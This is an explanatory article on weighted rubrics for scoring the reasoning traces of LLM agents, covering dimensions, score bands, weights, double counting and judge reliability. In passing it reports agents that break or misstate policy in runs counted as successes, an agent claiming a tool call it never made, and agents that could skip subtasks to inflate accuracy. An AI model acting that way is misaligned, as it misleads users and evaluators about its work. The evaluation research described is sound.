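# Weighted rubrics for scoring the reasoning of LLM agents: dimensions, score bands, weights and what they miss

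## What a weighted rubric for agent reasoning is

A weighted rubric for agent reasoning is a scoring scheme that reduces the record of an AI agent's work to one number. A judge, either a person or a language model, reads the record and scores several qualities separately, such as how thoroughly the agent gathered information or how soundly it argued. The total is an average of those scores, and some may count more than others. The method comes from schools and universities, where teachers use rubrics to grade essays, lab reports and presentations.

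An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, usually calling tools such as search, code or maps. An agent that books flights might look up the customer, search for seats, make a reservation and write a reply. The trace, which many authors call a "transcript" or "trajectory", is the complete record of a run, including the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, the agent may write in the trace that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

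### Why evaluators read the trace

An agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way, so checking only the outcome can miss faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows this with a simulated customer-support desk. An agent there can refund the correct amount without first checking that the customer is eligible, and still send the same reply, word for word, as an agent that did check. Mohammadi planted 300 faults in correct runs, one per run, and asked language models to find them. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged. On those four, a judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often because the text it saw was identical.

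When told to check each step of the trace, the same model flagged every fault of those four kinds and none of 100 clean runs. It was much weaker at finding faults in the reply. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies. The step-checking judge always caught one of the four promises, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. Checking the trace therefore does not replace checking the answer. The faults were also artificial and came one at a time, so a perfect score on them does not predict how well the judge would do on messier runs.

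*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all since superseded, on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes involved a violation, such as breaking the policy, misstating it to the customer or ignoring what the customer had asked for. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents tested, so the exact shares depend partly on one model's judgments.

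*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher figure for an older agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the successor benchmark τ²-bench, where 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score (83%) contained at least one violation. This figure counts minor and serious violations alike. The most common violation across that agent's runs was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade but which need not change the result. Doing arithmetic in prose instead of calling the required calculator is more serious, since it can introduce an error that nobody notices.

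Outcome checks can also be too strict. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking problem that Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing, even though it found a loophole in the policy that served the user better than the test's designers had foreseen.

These cases mostly concern rules and actions. For reasoning in the narrower sense, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, says the main reason for grading is "spurious reasoning", in which a faulty argument ends in a correct answer. An agent that got there by luck may fail on the next task, and the answer alone doesn't reveal that risk. Developers also want to know what to fix, and OpenAI's developer guide *Trace grading* recommends grading traces because they reveal more about why an agent succeeds or fails.

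### The parts of a rubric

In *Appropriate Criteria*, a review of rubrics in higher education, Brookhart (2018) defines a rubric as a list of criteria with descriptions of what each looks like at different levels of quality. The descriptions distinguish a rubric from a checklist, which offers only yes or no, and from a rating scale, which has levels ("excellent, good, fair, poor", or 1 to 5) but doesn't describe the work at each one. Some of the so-called rubrics that Brookhart found were actually rating scales.

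The dimensions of a rubric for agents are the broad qualities being scored, such as logical rigour. A criterion is a single requirement that a judge can check on its own, such as "the agent confirmed the opening hours before choosing the restaurant". A score band is a range of scores with a label and a description, such as "Good (6–7)". A weight is the share of the total score that the designer assigns to a dimension or criterion. Usage varies a good deal in the literature. Brookhart calls the broad qualities "criteria", and some benchmark builders call each single requirement "a rubric".

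A designer must also decide how finely to divide the judgment. A holistic rubric yields one overall grade, while an analytic rubric yields a grade for each dimension. Brookhart advises teachers that one overall decision is quicker and suits final grading, but separate grades are more useful as feedback. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric scoring, add reasons for separate scores that apply to model judges. Separate scores let researchers see which criteria the judge applies inconsistently, and let developers see where the agent is weak. They may also reduce halo, the tendency of a judge's general impression to make all its scores more alike, so the framework has the judge score each criterion in a separate call. Chen and colleagues add a third, finer type, the "atomic" rubric, in which every item is a minimal yes/no proposition.

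Anthropic's guide lists code, models and people as graders that can apply the rubric. A few lines of code can check cheaply and consistently that the agent called the required tool, but can't be used to judge whether the agent weighed two options sensibly. People can judge this, but they are expensive. Models can grade open-ended work on a large scale, but their scores vary from run to run and need calibration against human scores.

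### The Tongji rubric

A rubric from Tongji University in Shanghai has all of these parts and is short enough to examine in full. *A Study on Individual Spatiotemporal Activity Generation Method* (Zhang, Hu and Wang, 2025) tries to generate realistic days for people in Lujiazui, the city's financial district, using language models. Each simulated day describes where an office worker or visitor goes, when, by what route and why. Planners could use them where real movement data are scarce or private. The agent reasons in five prescribed stages. It assesses the situation, identifies constraints and goals, generates options, compares them, and then decides and predicts the consequences. It can consult tools for time, maps, surroundings such as the weather, the person's memories, social contacts and ratings of places. One simulated day took on average 12 to 18 tool calls and about 8,000 tokens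 (the word fragments that language models read and write).

Nobody can mark such a day right or wrong, since no true answer exists for an invented person. The researchers therefore scored several things side by side, among them the plausibility of the finished day, for which they wrote a separate four-dimension rubric, and the quality of the reasoning behind it. The rubric for reasoning has five dimensions. Each takes a score from 0 to 10 and carries 20% of the total. In condensed form:

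| Dimension (20% each) | Excellent (8–10) | Good (6–7) | Fair (4–5) | Poor (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information collection completeness | Seeks out everything critical: time limits, location, preferences, resources, surroundings | Has the basics, with small omissions in important areas | Several critical gaps | Little or no useful gathering |
| Analytical thinking depth | Covers time, space, costs and benefits, risk and personal fit, and how they interact | Basic analysis, not deep enough | Superficial | Minimal or ineffective |
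| Logical reasoning rigour | Clear causal links, valid premises and supported conclusions at every step | Mostly sound, with some visible flaws | Gaps or contradictions | Confused and unreasonable |
| Decision-making rationality | Spots conflicts, trades off openly, considers alternatives, justifies the choice | Thin on trade-offs, justification unclear | Spots few conflicts, balances them superficially | No trade-offs, no justification |
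| Tool invocation strategy | Perfectly timed calls in a sensible, planned order | Mostly apt, with occasional misuse | Obvious problems, no strategy | Chaotic or absent |

By Chen and colleagues' definitions, this rubric is process-level because it scores the agent's steps rather than the product, and analytic because it scores each dimension separately. The score bands have wording faults. For example, a 7.5 falls into none of them.

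The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which used structured prompt templates to do scoring traditionally done by experts. Zhang and colleagues name it as the evaluation model for the whole study, but in their passage on reasoning they mention only "other large language models". They publish no comparison between its reasoning scores and those of human experts. Four open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, each generated 500 days in ten batches of 50. For each model, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest batch scores and averaged the other eight. The resulting reasoning scores ranged from 7.24 to 7.63.

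### From five scores to one number

Write x₁ to x₅ for the scores on the five dimensions and w₁ to w₅ for their weights. The total is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅ = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where Σ wᵢ = 1.

Because the weights sum to 1, the total stays on the same 0–10 scale as the scores. With every weight at 0.2, as in the Tongji rubric, S is the ordinary average. The hypothetical example below uses a judge's scores for one trace to compare equal weights with a version that gives information gathering a weight of 0.3 and tool use 0.1.

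| Dimension | Score | Contribution at 20% each | Contribution at 30, 20, 20, 20 and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Analysis | 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Logic | 7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Decisions | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tools | 9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | | **7.0** | **6.9** |

The second scheme moves a tenth of the weight from a dimension scored 9 to one scored 8, so the total falls by a tenth of a point. An agent that scored 7 on every dimension would get 7.0 under both schemes, but a developer would hardly consider the two agents alike. The first agent is weak at making decisions, but its skill with tools makes up for this in the average, an effect called compensation.

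Rubrics made of yes/no criteria need a slightly different form. The number of criteria usually differs from task to task, and their weights add up to a different sum each time. The designer therefore divides by that sum:

s = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if the work meets criterion i and 0 if it does not.

If three criteria have weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 and the work meets the first and the last, then the score is s = 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.7. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used this formula for a benchmark of research agents with 203 tasks and 4,014 criteria, about 20 per task. Annotators gave each criterion a weight between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. The final score is the plain average over tasks, so every task counts equally, however many criteria it has. The formula is still a weighted average, because dividing each weight by the sum of the weights beforehand gives weights that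 add to 1.

Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative weights for things the work should not contain. Penalties reduce the numerator, while the denominator includes only the positive weights. The software raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. Work that earns 5 of 6 possible points and triggers a penalty of 2 scores (5 − 2) / 6 = 0.5.

### Reliability and validity

Such a score can be judged on its reliability and its validity. Reliability is how consistently repeated scoring of the same work gives the same result. If a judge gives a trace 7 for logic today and 5 tomorrow, or if two judges differ by that much, then a gap of half a point between two agents may be noise. Validity is how well the evidence supports what people take the score to mean. A 7.6 for "reasoning capability" is primarily a judge's assessment of a text. To treat it as a measure of how well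 the agent reasons, we would want evidence, for example that traces with real logical errors get lower scores.

A model judge can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. Wang and colleagues had two or three experts mark each of 20 reports against its criteria, 402 in all, and then ran several model judges three times on the same material. Gemini 3.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, gave the same verdict all three times on 99.0% of the criteria but agreed with the experts on only 75.62%. Running it again would have reproduced nearly all of its mistakes. The experts themselves disagreed at first on 65 of the 402 criteria and settled these by discussion, so their verdicts also involve some judgment.

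### Where such rubrics are in use

Benchmarks are the most visible use of weighted rubrics in 2026, though many of them apply the rubric to the finished product. LIFESEARCH, for example, scores the agent's final report and not its trace; the best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 63.4%. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical agents, is closer to the Tongji design. A model judge with a reference solution scores intermediate work, such as a solution plan or a suggested repair, against three to five criteria written by domain experts, and a weighted scheme combines the scores. In a manual review of a random tenth of the cases, human annotations and the judge's scores agreed more than 96% of the time.

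Monitoring systems also use model judges, though not necessarily weighted averages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal agents so that staff can intervene before an incident escalates. A model-based reviewer sits between probes of the network's internal activations and an agent that investigates further.

In training, the rubric score becomes a reward. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, and for code or mathematics a program can often supply that reward by checking the answer. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics as a way to extend the method to work that no program can check. In long agent runs, a single reward at the end doesn't show which steps deserved it, a problem known as credit assignment. *DRACO* (2026) addresses this with rubrics tailored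 to each run. A language model reads the agent's instructions and its trace, then adds new criteria to those already derived from the instructions alone.

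## Choosing and defining the dimensions

The designer of a rubric has to decide which qualities matter and which visible features of a trace count as evidence of each, because a judge can't observe a quality like logical rigour directly. For logical rigour, the judge can see whether tool results support or contradict the stated premises and whether the conclusion follows.

A hypothetical run of the Tongji agent helps distinguish its five dimensions. The agent plans a weekday for an office worker in Lujiazui who finishes at 5.30 p.m. and wants to see an exhibition. It never looks up the museum's hours and sends the worker there at 6, an hour after closing time.

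### The five dimensions in a trace

Information collection completeness covers what the agent found out before it settled on a plan. A judge can list the facts the plan depends on and check whether the agent looked each one up, took it from the task or assumed it. A strong trace would contain the museum's actual hours, the walking time and the weather rather than guesses. The number of searches is a poor guide, since ten restaurant searches don't make up for not knowing when the museum closes. *ARCO* (2026), a method that scores agents on criteria written for each step, checks finer details, such as whether a query is well targeted and whether the agent avoids redundant searches. These checks would also catch wasted effort, which "completeness" doesn't cover.

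Analytical thinking depth concerns how the agent connects its facts to reach a decision. For example, it might reason that rain slows the walk, a slower walk uses up the lunch break, and so a nearer restaurant is the better choice. A trace that lists weather, cost and distance but never uses them is shallow. Length is easy to mistake for depth. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a training-data rubric designed to avoid rewarding traces merely for being fluent or verbose. One practical test is to delete part of the analysis and see whether the decision loses any support.

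Logical reasoning rigour concerns the steps from one statement to the next. An agent that writes that the museum closes at 5 and then schedules a visit for 6 has contradicted itself. The agent in the example has not, because its plan follows from its assumption that the museum is open in the evening. However, the top band also requires "valid premises", so a judge may mark down logic because the assumption is false. The designer can prevent this by defining rigour as whether conclusions follow from the premises the agent had, and scoring the truth of those premises under another dimension.

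For decision-making rationality, the judge looks at the options the agent compared, the conflicts it noticed and its reasons for choosing. In a strong trace, the agent might compare a weekday visit with a Saturday one and explain its choice rather than take its first idea. Comparing options is also analysis, so the same sentences can earn marks for depth. The definition leaves open whether to judge the decision by what the agent knew or by what it should have found out. The evening visit was reasonable given what the agent knew, but if it should have found out the closing time, the visit was a mistake, and that omission lowers yet another score.

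Tool invocation strategy is the easiest dimension to observe, because the log records every call. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for models that score agent runs, includes a judge prompt with faults that anyone can verify from the log. An agent that claims to have used a tool it never called gets the lowest score. Needlessly repeating a call with equivalent parameters is also a fault. Whether the agent planned its calls well is more a matter of opinion. This dimension overlaps with information gathering, because the Tongji agent gets many of its facts through tools. A judge could count the missing call about opening hours under both dimensions.

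### Other ways to divide the work

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses dimensions that are easier to count. It tests 20 language models on 104 tasks that require tools from 28 live servers, which use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Programs check that each tool exists, that its inputs have the right form and that the call runs. A model judge then scores six sub-dimensions from 1 to 10, using the final answer and a summary of the trace. Averaging these scores in pairs gives three broader scores.

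| Broad dimension | Sub-dimension | What the judge estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Task fulfilment | Share of requirements met |
| Task completion | Grounding | Share of claims that tool outputs support |
| Tool usage | Tool appropriateness | Share of tools well chosen for their subtasks |
| Tool usage | Parameter accuracy | Share of calls with accurate and complete inputs |
| Planning | Dependency awareness | Share of linked steps carried out correctly |
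| Planning | Parallelism and efficiency | Share of redundant calls, and of possible parallel work done in parallel |

Proportions of this kind give a judge a more concrete standard than a word like "depth". But no sub-dimension covers how well the agent weighed its options, which the Tongji rubric scores under decisions. The Tongji rubric has no separate dimension for grounding, so an agent that misreported what a tool returned would probably lose marks only under logic, for an invalid premise.

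Some designers vary the dimensions with the kind of work. *Correct Is Not Enough* uses one set of five dimensions for code and another for mathematics. Both include understanding the problem, the quality of the plan and the coherence of the steps, but only the mathematical set includes correct calculation. *PDEU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of personalised planning, divides the work by stage. An initial plan must meet six criteria, including actionable steps, correct order and feasibility under the constraints. A separate set applies when the agent revises its plan after seeing tool results.

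### Counting one mistake several times

Suppose a judge deducts 3 points from the museum plan for information gathering, 2 for depth and 2 for decision rationality. If dᵢ is the number of points lost on dimension i and wᵢ is its weight, then the total falls by

Σ wᵢdᵢ = 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4.

The same mistake would lower the overall score by only 0.6 if it counted under information gathering alone. Reweighting hardly helps. If the designer halves the weight of information gathering to 10% and gives the other four dimensions 22.5% each, the mistake still lowers the score by 1.2. It is counted more than once because the dimensions' definitions overlap, and this continues as long as the overlapping dimensions all carry some weight. Successes are also counted more than once, since one well-chosen search can raise all three scores.

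Published rubrics have similar overlaps. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which scores the traces of software agents, gives 25% of the weight to "information gain and progress" and 25% to "strategic value". Both descriptions include progress towards a solution, so an agent that gets stuck can lose marks on two dimensions that together make up half the total.

In MCP-Bench the overlap comes from the judge's instructions. The judge may count work as "perfectly executed" only if it has the best tools, ideal inputs, no redundancy, proper error handling, efficient execution and concise output. In the prompt's example, a task completed correctly but with one redundant call counts as 0% perfect. Since most of the sub-dimensions use this test, a redundant call can lower the scores for tool choice and task fulfilment as well as efficiency. The published averages for task fulfilment and dependency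 awareness correlate at about 0.99 across the 20 models. Double counting could explain this, but so could a halo effect, or stronger models being better at both. Whatever the cause, each of these two scores adds little to what the other shows about how the models differ.

Yes/no criteria have the same problem. *DRACO* computes its reward as (p − f) / (p + f), where p is the number of criteria a run passes and f the number it fails. Four passes and one failure give 0.6. If a second criterion repeats the failed one, the same run scores (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. The researchers therefore instruct the model that writes the criteria to keep them mutually exclusive.

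Related criteria aren't necessarily redundant. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) suggests imagining the rubric without one of its criteria. The criterion is redundant if removing it would change only how points are allocated, not what the rubric evaluates. By this check, "the code compiles" and "the code passes its tests" aren't redundant, because code must compile to pass its tests but may compile and still fail them. The five Tongji dimensions aren't redundant either, since an agent can gather every fact and still decide badly. But one mistake can lower the scores on several dimensions, so the average counts its consequences repeatedly. A designer might want this, because a missed fact that ruins a plan is worse than a harmless one, but should choose it deliberately.

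Clearer boundaries can reduce the overlap. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark in which agents plan scientific experiments, the judge scores one dimension per prompt. The prompt specifies which parts of the trace to examine and includes a "Do not reward" list. A Tongji judge scoring decisions could similarly be instructed to assess the choice based on what the agent knew and give no credit for thorough searching.

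Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DailyReport*, build the separation into the calculation. Their benchmark divides 150 everyday search tasks into subtasks, and a judge first scores whether the agent did what each subtask required. Factuality counts only to the extent that it did:

F = Σ aₖfₖ / Σ aₖ,

where aₖ is the score for following the instruction in subtask k (0, 0.5 or 1) and fₖ is the factuality score. The sums cover the subtasks that have a factuality criterion. An agent that completes one of two such subtasks with a factuality of 0.9, and omits the other, scores 0.5 for following instructions and 0.9 for factuality. An ordinary average would put its factuality at 0.45 and so penalise the omission twice.

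The drawback is that an agent can look more accurate by skipping the subtasks where it would have made errors. That probably mattered little here, since all 17 systems scored at least 0.917 for following instructions. Another remedy is to give correlated criteria less weight.

### Criteria written for each task

General dimensions leave the judge to work out what they mean for a particular task. In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people did this in advance by writing criteria for each prompt. The benchmark has 101 prompts for agents that search the web and write long reports, with 20 to 43 criteria per prompt and 2,593 in all. The criteria apply to the finished report, not the trace.

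One expert drafted the prompt and its criteria, a second returned them for revision until satisfied, and a third made the final changes. No language model wrote any of the criteria. In the researchers' illustration, a first draft asks roughly whether the answer talked about different stuff like politics, while the final version requires the answer to cover at least five areas of society and gives examples. The researchers define an expert as someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is good at designing tasks. The experts chose fields they knew but weren't necessarily specialists in them, which matters for the prompts on history and philosophy.

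Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5, whether positive or negative, are mandatory, and the rest are optional. On a prompt about whether social media has done society more good than harm, an answer earns 5 points for covering at least five areas and 3 for discussing a policy response, but loses 4 for making blanket statements without citations. The researchers sort all the criteria into six groups, which they call axes.

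| Axis | Share of criteria | Example of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit requirements | 39.4% | Mentioning a treatment's side effects when the user asked only for an explanation |
| Explicit requirements | 27.7% | Comparing two products and recommending one, as asked |
| Synthesis of information | 15.8% | Drawing overall trends from several studies |
| Communication quality | 7.8% | Writing clearly for a general audience |
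| Instruction following | 5.8% | Leaving out a topic that the user excluded |
| References | 3.5% | Citing sources that support the claims |

The score is calculated from the individual criteria, so an axis counts for more if it has more criteria or if their weights are larger. The shares in the table reflect what the experts happened to write. In the Tongji rubric, by contrast, each dimension counts for 20% no matter how many things the judge looks for in it.

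Implicit requirements made up 39.4% of the criteria, and between 45% and 49% of the failed criteria in an average task that included them. They are therefore a smaller weakness than their share of the failures alone suggests.

*AdaRubric* (2026) argues against using the same dimensions for every task. Helpfulness and fluency suit chat assistants, but an agent that calls several programs in sequence needs to choose the right programs, give them correct inputs and recover from errors. The method uses a language model to generate dimensions for each task, which costs far less than having experts write them.

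Tailored criteria can require the agent to check the museum's hours, which no general rubric could, but their scores don't have a common meaning across tasks. An average of 0.7 over the ResearchRubrics prompts means roughly that the reports met 70% of the weighted expectations, after penalties, and doesn't describe any one ability. With general dimensions, a developer can at least say that an agent is weaker at making decisions than at gathering information, provided that judges apply the definitions the same way from task to task.

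### Missing and irrelevant qualities

In measurement theory, a construct is the quality that a score is supposed to measure. A rubric under-represents the construct if it has no dimension or criterion for something that matters. The opposite fault is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores differ because of something unrelated to the construct.

To find missing criteria, Aich and colleagues list everything a task requires and check that at least one criterion covers each item. In their example, the task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric scores only tone, grammar and spelling. The Tongji rubric for reasoning has no dimension for recovery from errors or for whether the finished plan matches the reasoning, so neither affects the reasoning score. An agent could compare three restaurants well and then send the worker to a fourth. This mismatch might not lower the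 score on the separate rubric for the finished day either, because the fourth restaurant could be plausible.

Irrelevant influences on a score can be harder to identify. In ResearchRubrics, longer reports scored somewhat higher. The correlation between length and score was 0.28 for Google's research agent, 0.25 for OpenAI's and 0.17 for Perplexity's, though the Perplexity result could be due to chance. The judge may have rewarded padding, but longer reports may also contain more of what the criteria require. Sharma and colleagues note that separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies length while keeping the information constant.

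An agent can also lose points for problems in its environment, such as an unavailable service. To avoid this, *PDEU-Bench* scores plan execution only on whether the tool inputs reflect the user's preferences, not on the quality of the responses. MCP-Bench is less consistent, since its prompt tells the judge to ignore verbosity but also requires concise output for perfect execution.

The rubric that Zhang and colleagues wrote for the finished day has four dimensions, weighted at 25% each: the logic of the timing, the coherence of the activities' purposes, the match with the person, and authenticity. The top bands of three of them also reward optimal choices. For timing, the day must fully reflect "individual utility maximization under time constraints". This conflicts with the aim of simulating realistic days and with the researchers' own framework, which draws on bounded rationality, the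 idea that people with limited time and information often settle for something good enough. Real office workers sometimes take the slow route or queue for a mediocre lunch. A judge who applied these bands literally would mark down such a day on three dimensions, even though it is realistic.

### Deriving dimensions from evidence

Chen and colleagues identify three bases for choosing dimensions: the requirements of the task, the observed behaviour of models, and outside knowledge such as professional standards. Designers often choose dimensions because they sound sensible, which is a weaker basis than any of these.

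Surveying practitioners is one way to establish what matters. Professional licensing bodies do this when they design exams, asking people in the job which tasks they perform and how important each one is. For the Tongji agent, a survey could ask urban planners what they would check before relying on a simulated day. It would probably miss faults peculiar to agents, such as reporting a tool call that never happened, because planners wouldn't think to mention them.

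Expert review starts from a draft. Each member of a panel says whether a criterion is essential, and the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975, summarises the votes:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2),

where n of the N experts call the criterion essential. Four votes out of five give 0.6, and two out of five give −0.2. Since the panel votes on criteria that already exist, the ratio can't reveal what the draft has left out. Aich and colleagues used five simulated experts, which makes the method cheap but replaces professional opinion with that of a language model.

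They also tested whether a model could diagnose a faulty rubric by reading it. They took 60 rubrics written by people, introduced one kind of fault at a time, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault or say that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple classifier using numerical measures such as the CVR reached 75.0% on the damaged rubrics. But it had an advantage, because it was given the changes in those measures from each undamaged original, and the designer of a new rubric has no such original to compare against.

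Designers can also read traces, group the faults they find and turn the recurring ones into criteria. Aich and colleagues built their list of rubric faults in a similar way, from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. They worked in four rounds and stopped when the experts agreed that further rubrics revealed no new kinds of fault. The same stopping rule would suit a study of agent traces.

*DRACO* automates part of this process. It adds criteria based on the agent's runs, then discards any criterion that every run passed. This makes sense in training, where such a criterion can't help distinguish better runs from worse ones, but it would be risky in a benchmark. For example, a rule against unauthorised payments should stay in the rubric even if every current agent obeys it.

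### Few broad dimensions or many narrow criteria

Five broad dimensions are quick to write and fit almost any task. They can also cover qualities of the work as a whole, such as coherence. A plan for a day may satisfy twenty separate requirements and still make little sense overall.

Narrow criteria are easier to verify. Two judges may disagree about an agent's analytical depth, but they should agree on whether it looked up the museum's hours, and the developer can see from a failed criterion what went wrong. However, narrow criteria take a lot of work to produce. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per prompt. Narrow criteria also reward only what their writers foresaw, and some can be met superficially. An agent can satisfy a requirement for five areas of society by naming five, unless other criteria test what it writes about them.

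*DRACO* compares training the same model with one fixed set of criteria and with criteria generated for each task. Programs checked the results on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. When the training method credited individual steps, tailored criteria raised the success rate from 81.9% to 85.3% on ordinary tasks and from 59.4% to 61.5% on tasks with unfamiliar apps. Without credit for individual steps, the rate rose from 81.1% to 82.1% on ordinary tasks but fell from 60.5% to 59.3% on the unfamiliar ones. Tailoring therefore seems to help a little, but not always. Both versions used pass/fail criteria, so the experiment doesn't show how either would compare with five broad scores.

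Merging criteria can improve a rubric's score on some measures of quality while making the rubric worse. When Aich and colleagues merged pairs of criteria, the average relevance of the criteria rose because each compound criterion touched on more of the task. But a judge could no longer give credit for meeting only one part of a compound criterion.

For most agent rubrics, it is better to group narrow criteria under a few broad dimensions and average within each dimension first. Suppose information gathering and decision-making are meant to count equally, but the first has ten yes/no criteria and the second has two. If all twelve criteria are pooled with equal weight, information gathering determines 83% of the score. Averaging each dimension separately and then weighting the two averages equally keeps each at half.

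## Score bands and the descriptions attached to them

To score a trace with bands, the judge picks the description that fits it best, then chooses a number from that band's range. A judge who decides that the museum plan's logic is "Good" can still give it 6 or 7, and rubrics usually don't explain how to choose between them.

Designers anchor a scale by tying its levels to fixed references. A bare label such as "Good" is a weak anchor because judges differ in what they consider good work. A description of the work expected at each level leaves them less room to differ. A worked example (a real trace with its score and the reasons for it) helps further by showing how to apply the description.

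### The Tongji bands line by line

In the Tongji rubric for reasoning, "Poor" covers four whole numbers, "Fair" and "Good" two each, and "Excellent" three. If a judge always chose the middle of the band, the four levels would score 1.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 9. A drop from Good to Fair would then lower the score by 2 points and a drop from Fair to Poor by 3, although the descriptions give no indication that the lower step is bigger.

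The wide bands also let the judge's habits influence the exact score. An 8 and a 10 share the same description, but choosing 8 rather than 10 on one dimension lowers the total by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, slightly more than the 0.39 between the best and worst of the four models. Such habits could change the models' order if they favoured a particular writing style, but not if they affected all the models equally.

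There are gaps between the bands. Whole-number scores never fall in them, but averages do. The four models' reasoning scores were 7.24, 7.55, 7.62 and 7.63, all between the end of "Good" at 7 and the start of "Excellent" at 8. Each band describes a single dimension, so it wouldn't explain an average anyway. Zhang and colleagues use separate cut-offs for the finished day's total score, where "Good" runs from 7.0 to 8.4, so a 7.5 is "Good" there but has no label in their reasoning rubric.

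The band descriptions also don't cover every case. For information gathering, "Excellent" requires all critical information, "Good" allows "minor omissions" and "Fair" means "multiple critical gaps". The museum plan has one critical gap, the closing time, so it fits none of these. One judge might call the omission minor and give the plan a 7, while another might give it a 4.

For analytical depth, the top band requires "comprehensive" analysis of time, space, costs and benefits, risk and personal fit. Below that, "Good" means "insufficient depth" and "Fair" means "superficial". These descriptions are nearly the same, yet the judge must use them to separate a 6 from a 5. The bands also don't clearly cover a thorough analysis that leaves out risk, since it is neither comprehensive nor basic.

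The logic bands overlap. An argument that is sound apart from one contradiction fits both "Good", which allows some deficiencies in generally sound logic, and "Fair", which covers "logical gaps or contradictions".

Decision-making rationality has the oddest wording, because its "Good" band describes only faults ("Insufficient consideration of trade-offs with unclear decision justification"). A 6 or 7 therefore means decent work if the judge went by the label, but weak work if the judge went by the description. The "Fair" band describes limited identification of conflicts and superficial balancing, and it is hard to tell whether that is worse than the "Good" description. A designer can check for this problem by removing the labels and asking colleagues to rank the descriptions.

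For tool use, the top band requires "perfect timing" but only "reasonable sequencing". A typical simulated day has 12 to 18 calls, and one badly timed call rules out an 8. The researchers' description of this dimension also includes how the agent sets the parameters of its calls, but no band mentions parameters. A judge therefore has no guidance on how to score a call that is well timed but has the wrong parameters, such as a search for the wrong street.

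The rubric for the finished day is better built in this respect. It has five bands of two points each, and most of its features recur from band to band. For example, the time allowed for travel between activities goes from "sufficient and feasible" through "basically feasible" and "too tight or too loose" to infeasible. A judge can follow one feature down the scale until the description fits, though words like "basically" still leave some doubt.

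### Anchoring levels in observable behaviour

A level is easier to apply if its description names something the judge can find in the trace. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses such rubrics to measure which values agents act on when two values conflict. Each item has a question, a weight and an observable behaviour for each score (0, 1 and 2), and the judge picks the behaviour that matches what the agent did. For the museum plan, an item could give 2 if the agent looked up the opening hours and scheduled the visit within them, 1 if it looked them up but ignored them, and 0 if it never looked them up.

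Anchors this specific leave little room for disagreement, but they fit only one task. The benchmark has 4,335 tasks, so the researchers wrote a general template, used it to generate a rubric for each task, and had psychologists proofread the rubrics.

An agent's score for one value on one task adapts the formula for yes/no criteria to three levels:

A = R × Σ wᵢyᵢ / (2 Σ wᵢ),

where yᵢ is now 0, 1 or 2 and R sets the range. Suppose three items have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the agent scores 2, 1 and 0 on them. With R = 10, the result is 10 × 8/12 = 6.7. If a lenient judge gives full credit for the partial success on the middle item, the result rises to 10 × 10/12 = 8.3. On a three-level scale, every error of one level changes an item's contribution by half its weight.

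*Beyond Accuracy* provides some evidence on how lenient LLM judges are. Its agents choose up to five experiments to try to work out which of 20 chemical mechanisms lies behind a reaction. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored four steps of the reasoning as 0 (not demonstrated), 1 (partly demonstrated) or 2 (fully demonstrated). One of the researchers also scored 30 of the traces. On average, the models scored 0.15 points higher than the researcher for updating beliefs, 0.10 for telling hypotheses apart and 0.05 for designing the experiment, with no difference for predicting its result.

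Two chemists also scored some of the traces. Both models had given full marks for experiment design to 21 of these, and each chemist agreed in 20 cases. This is reassuring about full marks given by both models, but requiring two judges to agree filters out many borderline cases, so full marks from a single judge probably deserve less trust.

The examples in the descriptions help. For predictions, the agent gets 1 for a vague forecast such as "should increase rate" and 2 for specifying an observable way the mechanisms would differ, such as an early slowdown.

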